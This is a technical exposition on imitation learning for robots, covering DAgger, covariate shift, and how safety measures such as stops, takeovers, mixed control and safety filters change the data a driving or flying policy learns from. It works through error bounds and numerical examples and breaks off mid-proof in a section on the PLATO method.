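# Safeguards during robot training and how they change the data a policy learns from

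## Why a robot must train on the situations its own policy creates

In robot learning, a computer works out from data how a machine should act, instead of an engineer writing the rules by hand. The learned rule is called a policy. It is usually a neural network today, and it turns what the robot observes, such as a camera image or its wheel speed, into an action, such as a steering angle or throttle setting. Some of the data comes from a person or a conventional controller that already does the task well, and some comes from the robot's own attempts. Those attempts can injure people and break machines, so someone holds a stop button or takes the wheel, or software corrects dangerous commands before they reach the motors. These safeguards also change which situations and actions enter the data, and therefore what policy the robot learns.

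### The drifting car

Suppose an engineer records a careful driver for a few hours and trains a network to output the driver's steering angle for each camera image. The driver kept to the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there. When the network drives, it steers slightly wrong on one bend and the car ends up half a metre to the right. Few recorded images look like the view from this position, so the network's output is close to a guess and its next error is likely to be larger. The car drifts further and is off the road a few steps later.

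*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes this problem in ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. The person steered down the centre of the road, so the data contained no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each camera image into 14 further views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and to compute the steering that would bring it back. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a similar method at NVIDIA, which mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and used the left and right ones to supply the off-centre views. These methods work only for deviations that somebody thought of in advance.

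The expert is the person or conventional controller whose actions the policy imitates, and the learner is the policy while it is still in training. A state describes, at one time step, the robot's position, its speed and anything around it that affects what happens next. A controller's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that controller drives. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. Here the training data follow the expert's state distribution, while the states the car encounters on the road follow the learner's. A wrong steering angle changes the next image the learner receives, whereas a program that sorts photographs can mislabel one without changing the next.

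The drifting car was trained by behaviour cloning, which collects runs by an expert and fits a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training ends once the policy is fitted. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), behaviour cloning is still the dominant way to train networks that drive from raw camera images, and more recordings of the same kind do not by themselves fix its weakness.

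### DAgger

The standard answer is to let the learner drive and to ask the expert what it should have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
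3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states. These answers are the labels. The robot does not execute them.
4. Add the newly labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The method differs from cloning in step 2, where the learner's mistakes determine which states it reaches and the expert's labels show how to recover from those states.

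Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. The cloned policy did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were too similar. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get free when right next to one.

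### How fast the errors add up

Take a run of T time steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. For behaviour cloning, Ross and colleagues give the bound

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can raise the cost of every later step. As long as the learner agrees with the expert, it stays in states the expert visits, where its chance of disagreeing averages ε per step. The chance that it has disagreed by any given step is therefore at most Tε. The training error doesn't measure how the learner behaves after that, so the bound uses the worst case, an extra cost of 1 on every later step. Each of the T steps so adds at most Tε to the expected cost, for a total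 of at most T²ε. The bound is tight, because cloning does this badly on some problems.

DAgger measures the error on the learner's own states, and this allows a different count. Imagine that the learner drives the first part of a run and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert drives from the next step to the end. Each move of the handover then adds at most uε on average, and after T moves the learner drives the whole run:

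J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The linear result holds only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If the expert can bring the car back to normal within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. If one wrong action puts the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning is gone.

Suppose a car receives 50 commands a second, so that a 20-second run has 1,000 steps. If ε is one in 10,000 and u is 5, the cloning bound on extra cost is 100 and the linear bound is 0.5. For a 40-second run, the bounds are 400 and 1. This comparison slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same ε for both bounds. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds, which are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to fit. The guarantee also adds a constant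 and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Later theory complicates this contrast. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that error can also grow linearly with run length under cloning. Their result assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent exactly, one policy shared by all time steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these conditions, asking the expert for labels during training has no general benefit when labelling is measured in whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measured it in individual states instead. Their variant of DAgger requests one label per run, and it provably needs fewer labels than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from and a requested label does not cost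 too much more than a recorded one. On several simulated control tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half the labels.

Both results suit discrete choices better than continuous ones such as steering. A policy that chooses among left, right and straight on can match the expert exactly in most states, but one that outputs a steering angle is nearly always off by a little, so the probability of disagreement is close to 1 and the bounds above are too loose to be useful. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a smooth deterministic policy learns continuous actions from the expert's runs alone, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. They also list remedies: the policy may commit to several actions at a time or draw its actions at random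 in a way that depends heavily on the state, or the expert's data may be spread widely enough to begin with. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two such remedies, committing to several actions and collecting exploratory data. If the system is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid the exponential growth in error.

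A robot doesn't strictly have to train on the situations its own policy creates. Pomerleau's shifted images added variety to the training data without letting the network drive, and a cloned policy can do well where the assumptions behind cloning hold. They seldom hold for a car, because steering is continuous and the learner often lacks the expert's sensors, so it cannot copy the expert exactly. The learner's own driving is still the most direct source of the states it will reach.

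### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's labels with a reward, a number that scores each step. It adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. On-policy methods update the policy only from runs that the current policy drove. Off-policy methods can also use runs driven by another controller, such as an earlier version of the learner, a person, or a learner whose commands somebody corrected. But a record of past driving contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took, so the negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to offline reinforcement learning from expert runs, in which the policy learns from a fixed record and never acts for itself. Methods in which the policy does act need many attempts, often billions of steps in simulation according to Rowe and colleagues.

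### Letting a half-trained policy drive

Those attempts do little harm in a simulator. When the kart in the racing game fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle. Rowe and colleagues trained a camera-based driver with a form of DAgger in which the learner controls every vehicle on a simulated road, and its collisions damaged nothing. A real machine has no such reset, but DAgger still requires the learner to drive while it is bad at driving, and it can learn the most from the states just short of a crash.

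Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, faced this with a one-fifth-scale car that weighed 22 kg and ran at about 6 metres per second on a dirt track. One poor decision could mean weeks of repairs. Their expert was a conventional controller with costly positioning sensors, while the learner had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors. They compared cloning with DAgger on equal amounts of data, giving each policy three one-minute test runs. With 12,000 samples, the cloned policy completed 69% of the planned time on average and the DAgger policy completed all of it. One cloned policy crashed at a stretch of the boundary that the expert had rarely approached. The results show covariate shift on a physical car and show DAgger correcting it, but the comparison is small, and a cloned policy trained on only 3,000 samples also finished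 its runs, mainly by driving more slowly.

They did not let the learner drive unprotected. A safeguard is any measure that prevents harm during data collection, and four kinds recur in this field:

- A stop ends the run. Pan and colleagues had a button that disabled all motion.
- Mixed control has the expert choose some of the actions and the learner the rest. On the dirt track a random draw at each time step decided between them, with the expert's share falling from round to round.
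- A takeover gives the expert control for a stretch of time. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes the usual form: a person overrides the car when it makes a mistake, and the recording of that correction becomes training data.
- A safety filter is software that checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a forbidden state. Pomerleau built a rough forerunner, in which a second network, trained to avoid obstacles, took over the steering whenever it called for a sharp turn.

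With the last three, the robot may execute a different action from the one the learner proposed. A time step at which this happens is an override. A safeguard can also restrict the policy as a whole instead of its individual commands. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy collect data only if it satisfies a mathematical certificate of stability.

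All these arrangements assign three roles that are easy to confuse. Whoever drives during collection determines which states enter the data, whoever labels them determines which action the policy learns for each state, and whatever drives the robot in use determines which states the policy will have to handle.

| Method | Drives during collection | Supplies the labels | Drives in use |
|---|---|---|---|
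| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert | Policy |
| DAgger | Learner | Expert | Policy |
| DAgger with mixed control, as in Pan and colleagues | Expert or learner, at random | Expert | Policy |
| Learning from takeovers | Learner until the expert takes control | Expert, by driving | Policy, with or without a person on standby |
| Reinforcement learning behind a safety filter | Learner, through the filter | Nobody; rewards take the place of labels | Policy, with or without the filter |

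The choice of labeller matters more than the table suggests. A conventional controller can compute the right action for any state, but a person labelling single frames often can't identify it without feeling how the car responds. Pan and colleagues warn that DAgger with human labels can turn out as bad as cloning. A takeover avoids this difficulty because the person labels by driving, but it also stops the learner from driving just when its own states would be most informative.

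Even on the dirt track, the expert did some of the driving during data collection but none in the tests. In the last round of collection, it still had a 21% chance of choosing each action. When a run was about to end in a crash, a person stopped it by remote control or with the stop button, and Pan and colleagues left that run out of the training data.

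## How an override changes the data and the policy's error

The runs that Pan and colleagues discarded contained the learner's worst driving. The effect of takeovers and safety filters on the data is harder to see because they let a run continue.

Call whatever acts during an override the safe controller. It can be a person, a conventional controller or the safety filter itself. Write π for the learner and κ for the safe controller. Let G(s) be 1 if state s lies in the region where the gate gives control to the safe controller, and 0 if it doesn't. The data then come from a third controller b, which is the learner outside the gate's region and the safe controller inside it:

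b(s) = (1 − G(s)) π(s) + G(s) κ(s).

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to analyse reinforcement learning in which a teacher can overrule a student. Whether a safety filter intervenes also depends on the proposed action, so its region consists of state-action pairs, but the reasoning is the same. The training data follow the state distribution of b, while a robot that later works without the safeguard follows that of π.

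### Four changes to the data

Overrides remove dangerous states from the learner's experience. If a person always takes the wheel when the car comes within 30 centimetres of the kerb, the data contain no steps on which the learner drives closer than that, however long collection continues. The learner also never experiences states it could have reached only by driving through that strip.

The expert's driving also adds states that the learner might never have reached, because the expert chooses the angle and speed at which the car returns to its lane. According to *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), a run can leave the learner's state distribution soon after a human takes control. Returning control late makes this worse. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that an operator who hands back control by pressing a button may continue past the recovery into states that the policy already handles. Automatic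 switching returns control once the state and the policy's action resemble the demonstrations again, and average success over seven tasks was higher than with manual switching. In *RoboPocket* (2026), people record corrections with a phone and no robot, and the recorded states may not match the policy's because a hand moves differently from a robot.

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) limit the effect by stopping the episode as soon as a takeover ends. Otherwise the robot would begin the next part of its task from a state that the policy and the person had produced together. But they also want some states that only an expert creates, because ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover. They found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

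A little expert driving can make the data more varied. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment by Ross and colleagues, the early rounds of plain DAgger produced many records of Mario stuck in the same place. In another version, the expert chose half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, which freed Mario to cover more of the stage. The resulting policy travelled 3,030 units on average, compared with 2,980 for plain DAgger. Ross and colleagues tentatively attribute this small gain to the more varied data. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, also observe that methods in which a person decides when to take over tend to work well in practice, although long stretches of expert driving may move the robot far from the states the policy itself reaches.

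Overrides also change whose actions are recorded in the data. This helps imitation learning, where the expert's action is the label, but it can cause problems in reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues note that the student trains on samples from b, whose actions are not always the student's own, and that a large gap between the two state distributions can ruin the training. An on-policy method goes wrong if it credits the learner's proposed action with the reward produced by the safe controller's action.

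When the learner is overridden, the next recorded state follows from the executed action, so the data don't show what the proposed action would have led to. An override that prevented an accident therefore looks the same in the data as an unnecessary one. Xue and colleagues give the example of a student that tries to overtake a slow vehicle when a cautious teacher would stay behind it. If the gate overrides the student whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, and the data contain no evidence on whether overtaking would have been safe.

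How strongly each change appears depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | States that go missing | States that appear or become more common | Executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Everything after the stop, or the whole run if the engineers discard it | Starting states, because each stop leads to a new run | The learner's |
| Mixed control by random draw | None with certainty, but long stretches of the learner driving alone become rare | States that the expert's steps lead to | The learner's or the expert's |
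| Takeover | States past the point where the person steps in | The expert's way back and whatever follows from it | The expert's during the takeover |
| Safety filter | Forbidden states and any that lie behind them | States near the border of the permitted region | The filter's at each override |

### How far the two state distributions can drift apart

An argument called coupling gives an upper bound on the size of the shift. Suppose two cars have the same policy and starting position, and experience the same gusts of wind, sensor errors and random choices by the policy, but only one has a safeguard. Until the safeguard first overrides the policy, both cars execute the same actions and pass through the same states. The probability that they are in different states after t steps is therefore at most the probability of at least one override in those steps.

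Let p be the probability of an override at each step, given that none has happened so far. The protected car then completes t steps without an override with probability (1 − p)^t. The distance between two state distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states, a measure known as total variation. It can't exceed the probability that the two cars are in different states. If D(t) is the distance between protected and unprotected runs after t steps, then

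D(t) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^t ≤ pt.

At t = 100, the bound is 63% for p = 0.01 and 9.5% for p = 0.001. If p varies from step to step, the bound holds with the largest value of p.

Ross and colleagues prove the same result for mixed control, where the expert acts with probability β at each step. Their limit for a run of T steps is 2(1 − (1 − β)^T), with the factor of 2 because their distance measure is twice as large. Their proof relies on choosing who acts at random, independently of the state. The argument with two cars doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers a gate that acts only in dangerous places.

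The next step is from states to errors. Let the loss in each state lie between 0 and 1; it could be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. The average of such a quantity under two distributions differs by at most the distance between them, so after t steps

error in use ≤ error in protected runs + 1 − (1 − p)^t.

If p = 0.01, a policy that disagrees with the expert on 2% of protected steps could therefore disagree at step 100 in up to 65% of unprotected runs. The limit is lower at earlier steps because the run has had less time to diverge. Averaged over all 100 steps, the added term is 37% for p = 0.01 and 4.8% for p = 0.001.

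These additions matter because DAgger's linear guarantee uses the error on the learner's own, unprotected states. For example, with p = 0.001, a run of 100 steps, an error of one in 10,000 on protected states, and a cost of at most 5 for each wrong action, the bound on extra cost would be 0.05 without the shift. With the shift, the bound is about 24, nearly all from the 4.8% addition.

Both sides of the inequality refer to the same policy, run with and without protection. Training on the collected data produces a new policy with its own override rate and error, so the engineers need new protected runs to apply the bound to it. In DAgger with mixed control, they can lower the expert's share each round until the added term is negligible. With a gate, they can't lower the override rate directly, because it falls only if the learner stops triggering overrides. If one step in a hundred still triggers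 the gate in the last round, the term is as large as before.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the two cars never return to the same states after the first override, and the policy is always wrong in states found only in unprotected runs and always right in states found only in protected runs. But a safe controller may bring the protected car back to a state that the unprotected car soon reaches too. Pan and colleagues' experiment shows how loose the bound can be. With the expert's 21% share in the last round, the bound exceeds 90% after ten of a run's 3,000 steps, yet the resulting policy finished every test run.

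Xue and colleagues tighten the bound by accounting for how much each override changes the action. They discount each later step by a factor γ, and the distance, on a scale from 0 to 2, is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average of G(s) ‖κ(s) − π(s)‖. The last factor is the distance between the two controllers' action probabilities, on the same scale. If overrides occur on 1% of steps, γ is 0.99, and the controllers never choose the same action at an override, the limit is 1.98, barely below the maximum of 2. If their action probabilities differ by only 0.2, the limit is 0.198. The tighter bound therefore helps with controllers that choose actions at random. For two deterministic controllers, any difference counts as the full 2, so a one-degree steering correction counts as much as a full turn of the wheel. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a related bound that grows with time and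 with the divergence between the two controllers.

### A lane-keeping example

A car can be in the centre of its lane, at the edge, or deep in the danger zone beyond the edge. From the centre, it slips to the edge with probability 0.05 per step and otherwise stays there. From the edge, the learner steers it back to the centre with probability 0.6 and into the deep state with probability 0.4. In the deep state, the safeguard takes over and returns the car to the centre one step later.

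Each step in the centre leads to the deep state with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the safeguard acts about once per 50 centre steps. In 10,000 steps of protected driving, the car spends on average about 9,346 in the centre, 467 at the edge and 187 in the deep state, where the learner is never in control.

Without the safeguard, the learner crashes with probability q in the deep state and otherwise gets back to the centre. The chance of a crash per centre step is 0.02q, so the car lasts 50/q centre steps on average. That is 100 steps if q is 0.5 and 1,000 if q is 0.05.

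Suppose the training set contains only the steps on which the learner drove. Take two policies that behave identically in the centre and at the edge, but with q = 0.5 for one and q = 0.05 for the other. The safeguard acts before this difference can have any effect, so any given data set is as likely under one policy as under the other. The training loss, the loss on held-out protected runs and the number of overrides therefore carry no information about q, even though the car would survive ten times as long under the better policy without the safeguard. Ten unprotected visits to the deep state would almost certainly distinguish the two, since the better policy survives all ten with probability 60% and the worse one with probability 0.1%.

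Labels from the safe controller help only partly. If the training set includes its actions in the deep state, the loss measures whether the learner's proposals agree with them. However, deep steps make up only 1.9% of the data, so a policy with an average loss of 2% could be wrong on every one of them and right almost everywhere else. Engineers can avoid this problem by reporting the loss on override steps separately. Even then, q depends on what happens after an action that the learner was never allowed to execute. A real danger zone also has more than one state, and if the safe controller reacts promptly, the data never include the states further in.

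Discarding the interrupted runs biases the data further. If the engineers keep only runs without an override, every recorded visit to the edge ends back in the centre, although the true figure is 60%. A method that learns from outcomes would then estimate that the edge carries no risk. Pan and colleagues were less at risk of this error because their policy learned from the expert's labels, but they lost the labels for the approach to each crash.

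Real driving networks behave much like the two policies in the example. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on the same expert driving and compared how they rated possible paths for the car. The networks gave similar ratings in familiar scenes but disagreed widely in unfamiliar ones, where a single network could rate a catastrophic path highest. Such disagreement can indicate that a scene is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show which network is right.

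The example also shows how loose the coupling bound can be. The chance of at least one override in 100 centre steps is 87%. But in this model an unprotected car that survives the deep state returns to the centre just as a protected one does, so the two differ only if the unprotected car has crashed. The probability of such a crash is 63% for q = 0.5 and 9.5% for q = 0.05.

### Why reweighting can't bring back missing states

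The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that are rarer in the data than in use. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) defines the weight of an input as the ratio of its two densities, which for a robot is

w(s) = d_use(s) / d_data(s).

Here d_use(s) and d_data(s) are how often state s occurs in use and in the training data. Multiplying each loss by w(s) cancels d_data(s), so the weighted average over the data equals, in expectation, the average loss in use. This works only where d_data(s) is above zero, because a state that never occurs in the data contributes no loss to multiply.

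In the lane-keeping example, 95.2% of the steps on which the learner drove were in the centre and 4.8% were at the edge. In unprotected use up to the crash, the expected shares are 93.5% centre, 4.7% edge and 1.9% deep. Each state's weight is its expected share in unprotected use divided by its share of the learner's steps. The weight is 0.98 for both the centre and the edge, so weighting doesn't change the balance between them or the trained policy. The deep state has no defined weight, because the learner's steps include none in that state and the ratio is 0.019 divided by zero.

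*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides distribution shift into four cases by comparing the range of possible inputs in training and testing. The two ranges may be the same, the training range may be wider, the test range may be wider, or the two may overlap only in part. Importance weighting solves the first two cases. Data from a robot with a safeguard often fall into the fourth, because the safeguard removes some states and the expert adds others. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example of the same limit, in which no choice of weights can make a sample without women represent a population that includes them.

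Fang and colleagues extend the method to all four cases, but their extension needs examples from the missing range. It applies weights where the ranges overlap and adds an unweighted loss on validation data from outside the training range. For the car, somebody must first obtain labelled states from the danger zone, for instance in a simulator or on a closed track.

A few records of the learner driving on deep visits don't solve the problem either. Suppose the safeguard reacts too late on one deep visit in a hundred, leaving the learner in control. With 10,000 centre steps, there are about 200 deep visits, and the learner controls two of them. Each of these two records gets a weight of about 98, and together they determine what the policy learns about the most dangerous part of the road. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a handful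 of examples with very large weights can dominate training, and that finite-sample guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, which in practice it often isn't.

Weighting the training data is circular for robots, which isn't true of most uses of the method. Calculating the weights requires samples of the states the robot will meet in use, but those states depend on the policy that the weighted training will produce. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) handles this by running each new policy in a simulator, estimating its state distribution there, and repeating until the policy and weights settle. This approach needs no further labels from the expert, but it does need an accurate simulator and expert recordings that include every state the learner will visit.

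### When the shift does little harm

Spencer and colleagues also show when plain cloning is good enough. They compare how often the learner visits each state with how often the expert does, and write C for the largest ratio. If C is finite, the extra cost of a cloned policy is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, in the notation of the earlier bounds. In the earlier example of a 20-second run, T²ε is 100. If C is 10, TCuε is only 5. At C = 200 the two terms are equal, and the expert's coverage of the states the learner visits no longer improves the bound.

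The first term also applies to protected data, where C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a state occurs in unprotected use to how often it occurs in the data. In the lane-keeping example, excluding the deep state makes C infinite. If the training set includes the safe controller's labels from that state, C falls to about 1, because the state is then as common in the data as in use. This is the main argument for training on takeovers instead of discarding them. The argument is weaker on a real road, where an imperfect copy of the expert can drift beyond the last labelled state.

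Spencer and colleagues call a problem easy if the policy can represent the expert exactly. With enough data, the learner then makes no errors on the expert's states and so never leaves them. If the expert never enters the gate's region, neither does the learner, and the missing data don't matter. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time were easy and plain cloning performed excellently on them. A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a safeguard's effect on the data is harmless, because the learner may never have needed the missing states.

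The shift also does little harm if overrides are rare compared with the length of a run, so that pT is well below 1. Few real data collections meet this condition. At 50 commands a second, a one-minute run has 3,000 steps, and even one override per 10,000 steps gives a limit of 26% by the end of the run. The shift also does little harm if the safeguard stays on in use, because the robot then keeps meeting the states it trained on.

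A network can also handle new inputs by representing them much like familiar ones. Pan and colleagues plotted the camera images from training and testing in two dimensions and found that they formed clearly different groups, partly because the light had changed between days. The last hidden layer of the DAgger policy still produced similar features for both groups, while the cloned policy's features differed between them. The plots show only 3,000 points from each data set, and the training points exclude the discarded runs.

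## Choosing how much of the driving the expert does

The expert's share of the driving limits how far data collected with safeguards can differ from what the policy encounters without them. An engineer can set that share before a run begins. A random draw can choose whether the expert or the learner drives, or the learner can drive alone once it has passed a test. The expert can also drive more like the learner, or software can add small errors to the expert's commands. With these methods, nobody has to decide during the run when to switch control.

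### A random draw at every time step

DAgger allowed the expert and the learner to share control from the start, and Pan and colleagues tried this on a physical car in 2017. Their expert was a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the car to plan the next two seconds of driving, executes the first command and then replans. The expert's sensors cost more than $6,000, and the learner's cost less than $500. The car received steering and throttle commands 50 times a second. In round i, it executed the expert's command with probability 0.6^i and the learner's otherwise, so the expert's share was 60%, 36% and about 22% over the three rounds. The expert's command was the label at every step, whichever command the car executed.

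The first policy learned from 3,000 samples of pure expert driving, the equivalent of one minute. Each round then added one minute of mixed driving. For comparison, Pan and colleagues trained cloned policies on equal amounts of pure expert driving. Every policy drove three one-minute test runs without the expert:

| Training samples | Cloning: planned time completed | Cloning: average speed | DAgger: planned time completed | DAgger: average speed |
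|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | (starting policy) | |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

The expert averaged 6.05 m/s. All nine runs of the DAgger policies lasted the full minute, while the cloned policies trained on 6,000 to 12,000 samples lasted 31 to 41 seconds on average. The cloned policy trained on 3,000 samples never crashed, but it drove at only about 5 m/s. It steered better than the other cloned policies but matched the expert's throttle worse. Because a policy can complete its runs by driving slowly, the informative comparison is among the policies that drove at about 6 m/s.

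In the test runs, the DAgger policies' average disagreement with the expert fell from 0.090 after one round to 0.064 after three, while the cloned policies' stayed between 0.105 and 0.123. Pan and colleagues link the improvement to a theorem by Cheng and Boots, under which the sequence of policies converges if the expert keeps some share of the driving. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because it includes no DAgger run without mixing or with a different mixing schedule, and the additional data could also have caused the improvement. DAgger also started from the one cloned policy that never crashed.

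### How long the learner drove alone

The learner was still not close to driving on its own in the last round, even though the expert's share was down to 21%. At 50 commands a second, and if each draw is independent, the learner's average stretch of control lasts 4.6 steps, less than a tenth of a second. The longest stretch in a typical minute lasts a little over half a second. The probability that the learner keeps control for 50 steps in a row, or one full second, is 0.784^50, about 5 in a million. Including the first minute, when only the expert drove, the expert drove about 54% of the steps in the final data set.

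A car hardly responds to a single command that lasts 20 milliseconds, so it moves roughly as if it were following the average of the expert's and learner's commands, weighted by each one's share of the steps. Suppose each step under the learner moves the car 1 cm to the right, and each step under the expert removes a tenth of its distance from the centre line. If the expert's share is β, the two effects cancel and the car settles at 10(1 − β)/β cm from the centre. This distance is 7 cm in round one, 18 cm in round two and 36 cm in round three. Without the expert, the same learner would reach the edge of the 3-metre-wide track after 150 steps, or three seconds.

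The mixed data in this example contain no labels from near the edge, but the policy may not need any. If it learns from the labels at 36 cm to steer back, it won't reach the edge in use. This could explain how the DAgger policies finished every test run after so little driving of their own. The method is less suited to errors that take time to develop, such as a weave that grows over several seconds, because the expert keeps interrupting them.

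More rounds would bring the data closer to unprotected driving. With an expert share of 0.6^i, the coupling bound from the previous section does not fall below 10% at the end of a 3,000-step run until round 21. By then the mixing gives the car almost no protection, and its safety depends on how much the policy has learned.

Kahn and colleagues observed this trade-off in simulated flight in 2016. They compared four schedules for DAgger. In one, the expert flew all of the first round and none of the later ones. In the other three, the expert's share of the flying fell steadily to zero over all, half or a quarter of the rounds. Crashes during training became frequent as that share fell. A careful choice of schedule reduced them, but the results were sensitive to that choice.

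Both experiments used a conventional controller as the expert, but a human expert finds constant switching much harder to work with. Wang and Kantor note that the switching can make the system oscillate, which makes useful corrections difficult. They also note that many later methods let the expert decide when to return control.

### Runs that end in a stop

Even with the mixing, a person had to stop the car on some runs, and Pan and colleagues left those runs out of the training data.

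This removes both the labelled driving just before each crash and the ordinary driving earlier in the run. The remaining runs are those in which the learner's errors stayed small or the random draw happened to give the expert control at the right moment, so difficult states are rarer in the data than they were on the track.

For example, suppose that one run in three ends in a stop at the same bend, and that the car gets more than a metre off centre only in those runs. If the engineers discard those runs, their data will contain no labels for positions that far off centre, however many runs they collect. Keeping each run up to the moment of the stop would preserve those labels without any extra labelling, since the expert computes them while the car drives.

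Pan and colleagues don't report how many runs they discarded, and they didn't train a policy with those runs included, so the size of the effect is unknown. Because the sample counts also leave out the discarded driving, DAgger may have needed more time on the track than the comparison at equal sample counts suggests.

### An expert that drives like the learner

PLATO, Kahn and colleagues' method, never gives the learner control during training. A model predictive controller does all the driving but partly imitates the learner, so that it visits states similar to those the learner would visit. The controller has access to the robot's full state and a rough model of how the robot moves, while the learner receives only sensor readings.

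At each time step, the method solves two planning problems. The solution to one of them moves the robot:

ρ_λ = argmin over ρ of [ J_t(ρ) + λ KL(ρ ‖ π) ].

Here ρ is a candidate controller, J_t(ρ) is its expected cost from the current step onwards, and π is the learner. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. It compares the two controllers' action probabilities at the current step only, because the planner can't predict what the learner's sensors will register later. The other problem sets λ to zero, and its solution becomes the label. The learner therefore trains on what the expert would do if it ignored the learner, in states that the expert reached partly by imitating the learner.

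A simplified case shows how this differs from a random draw. The penalty on a steering command is c times the square of its distance from the expert's preferred angle, and the imitation term is the square of its distance from the learner's angle. If the expert prefers 0 degrees and the learner 10, the robot minimizes the sum of the two by executing 10/(1 + c) degrees. In open space an error does little harm, so c might be 0.1, and the robot executes 9.1 degrees. Close to a tree c might be 9, and it executes 1 degree. The robot therefore follows the expert more closely where errors are more dangerous.

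Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO on a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone flew through a winding canyon at 6 m/s and a dense forest at 2 m/s, using either a laser scanner or a camera with only 5 × 20 pixels. They trained ten policies for each method and scenario, collected two minutes of flight per round, and flew each policy 20 times after every round. PLATO averaged less than one crash per round of training, about as few as the unmodified controller. Its policies eventually flew at least as long without crashing as those trained with the other methods. Some DAgger schedules reached similar final performance, but they took more rounds and caused many more crashes during training.

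In another test, the training environment changed from canyon to forest halfway through. DAgger then crashed often because it let a policy trained only in the canyon fly among trees. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per run. All these results come from simulation, and Kahn and colleagues left trials on physical robots to future work.

The engineer has to choose λ. When λ is zero, the method is behaviour cloning. As λ grows without limit, the executed actions approach the learner's own, and the method approaches DAgger without mixing. Kahn and colleagues start at zero and raise λ until the cost of the robot's behaviour begins to rise. They find that a fairly wide range of values produces good policies.

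### A gap in PLATO's guarantee

Kahn and colleagues also give a theorem. Let ε_train be a limit on the divergence between the learner and the expert's labels in the states of the data set. Let ε_gap be a limit on the divergence between the executed actions and the learner's, in every state. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. If λ is large enough for ε_gap to shrink in proportion to 1/T², the theorem states that

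J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u√ε_train · O(T) + O(1),

where O(T) stands for a quantity that grows at most in proportion to T. This would match DAgger's linear guarantee without the learner ever driving.

The proof begins like DAgger's. The learner's extra cost is at most u times its probability of disagreeing with the expert, summed over the states that the learner visits. Those states aren't in the data, so the proof replaces them with the states that PLATO's controller visits. At step t, this replacement adds at most

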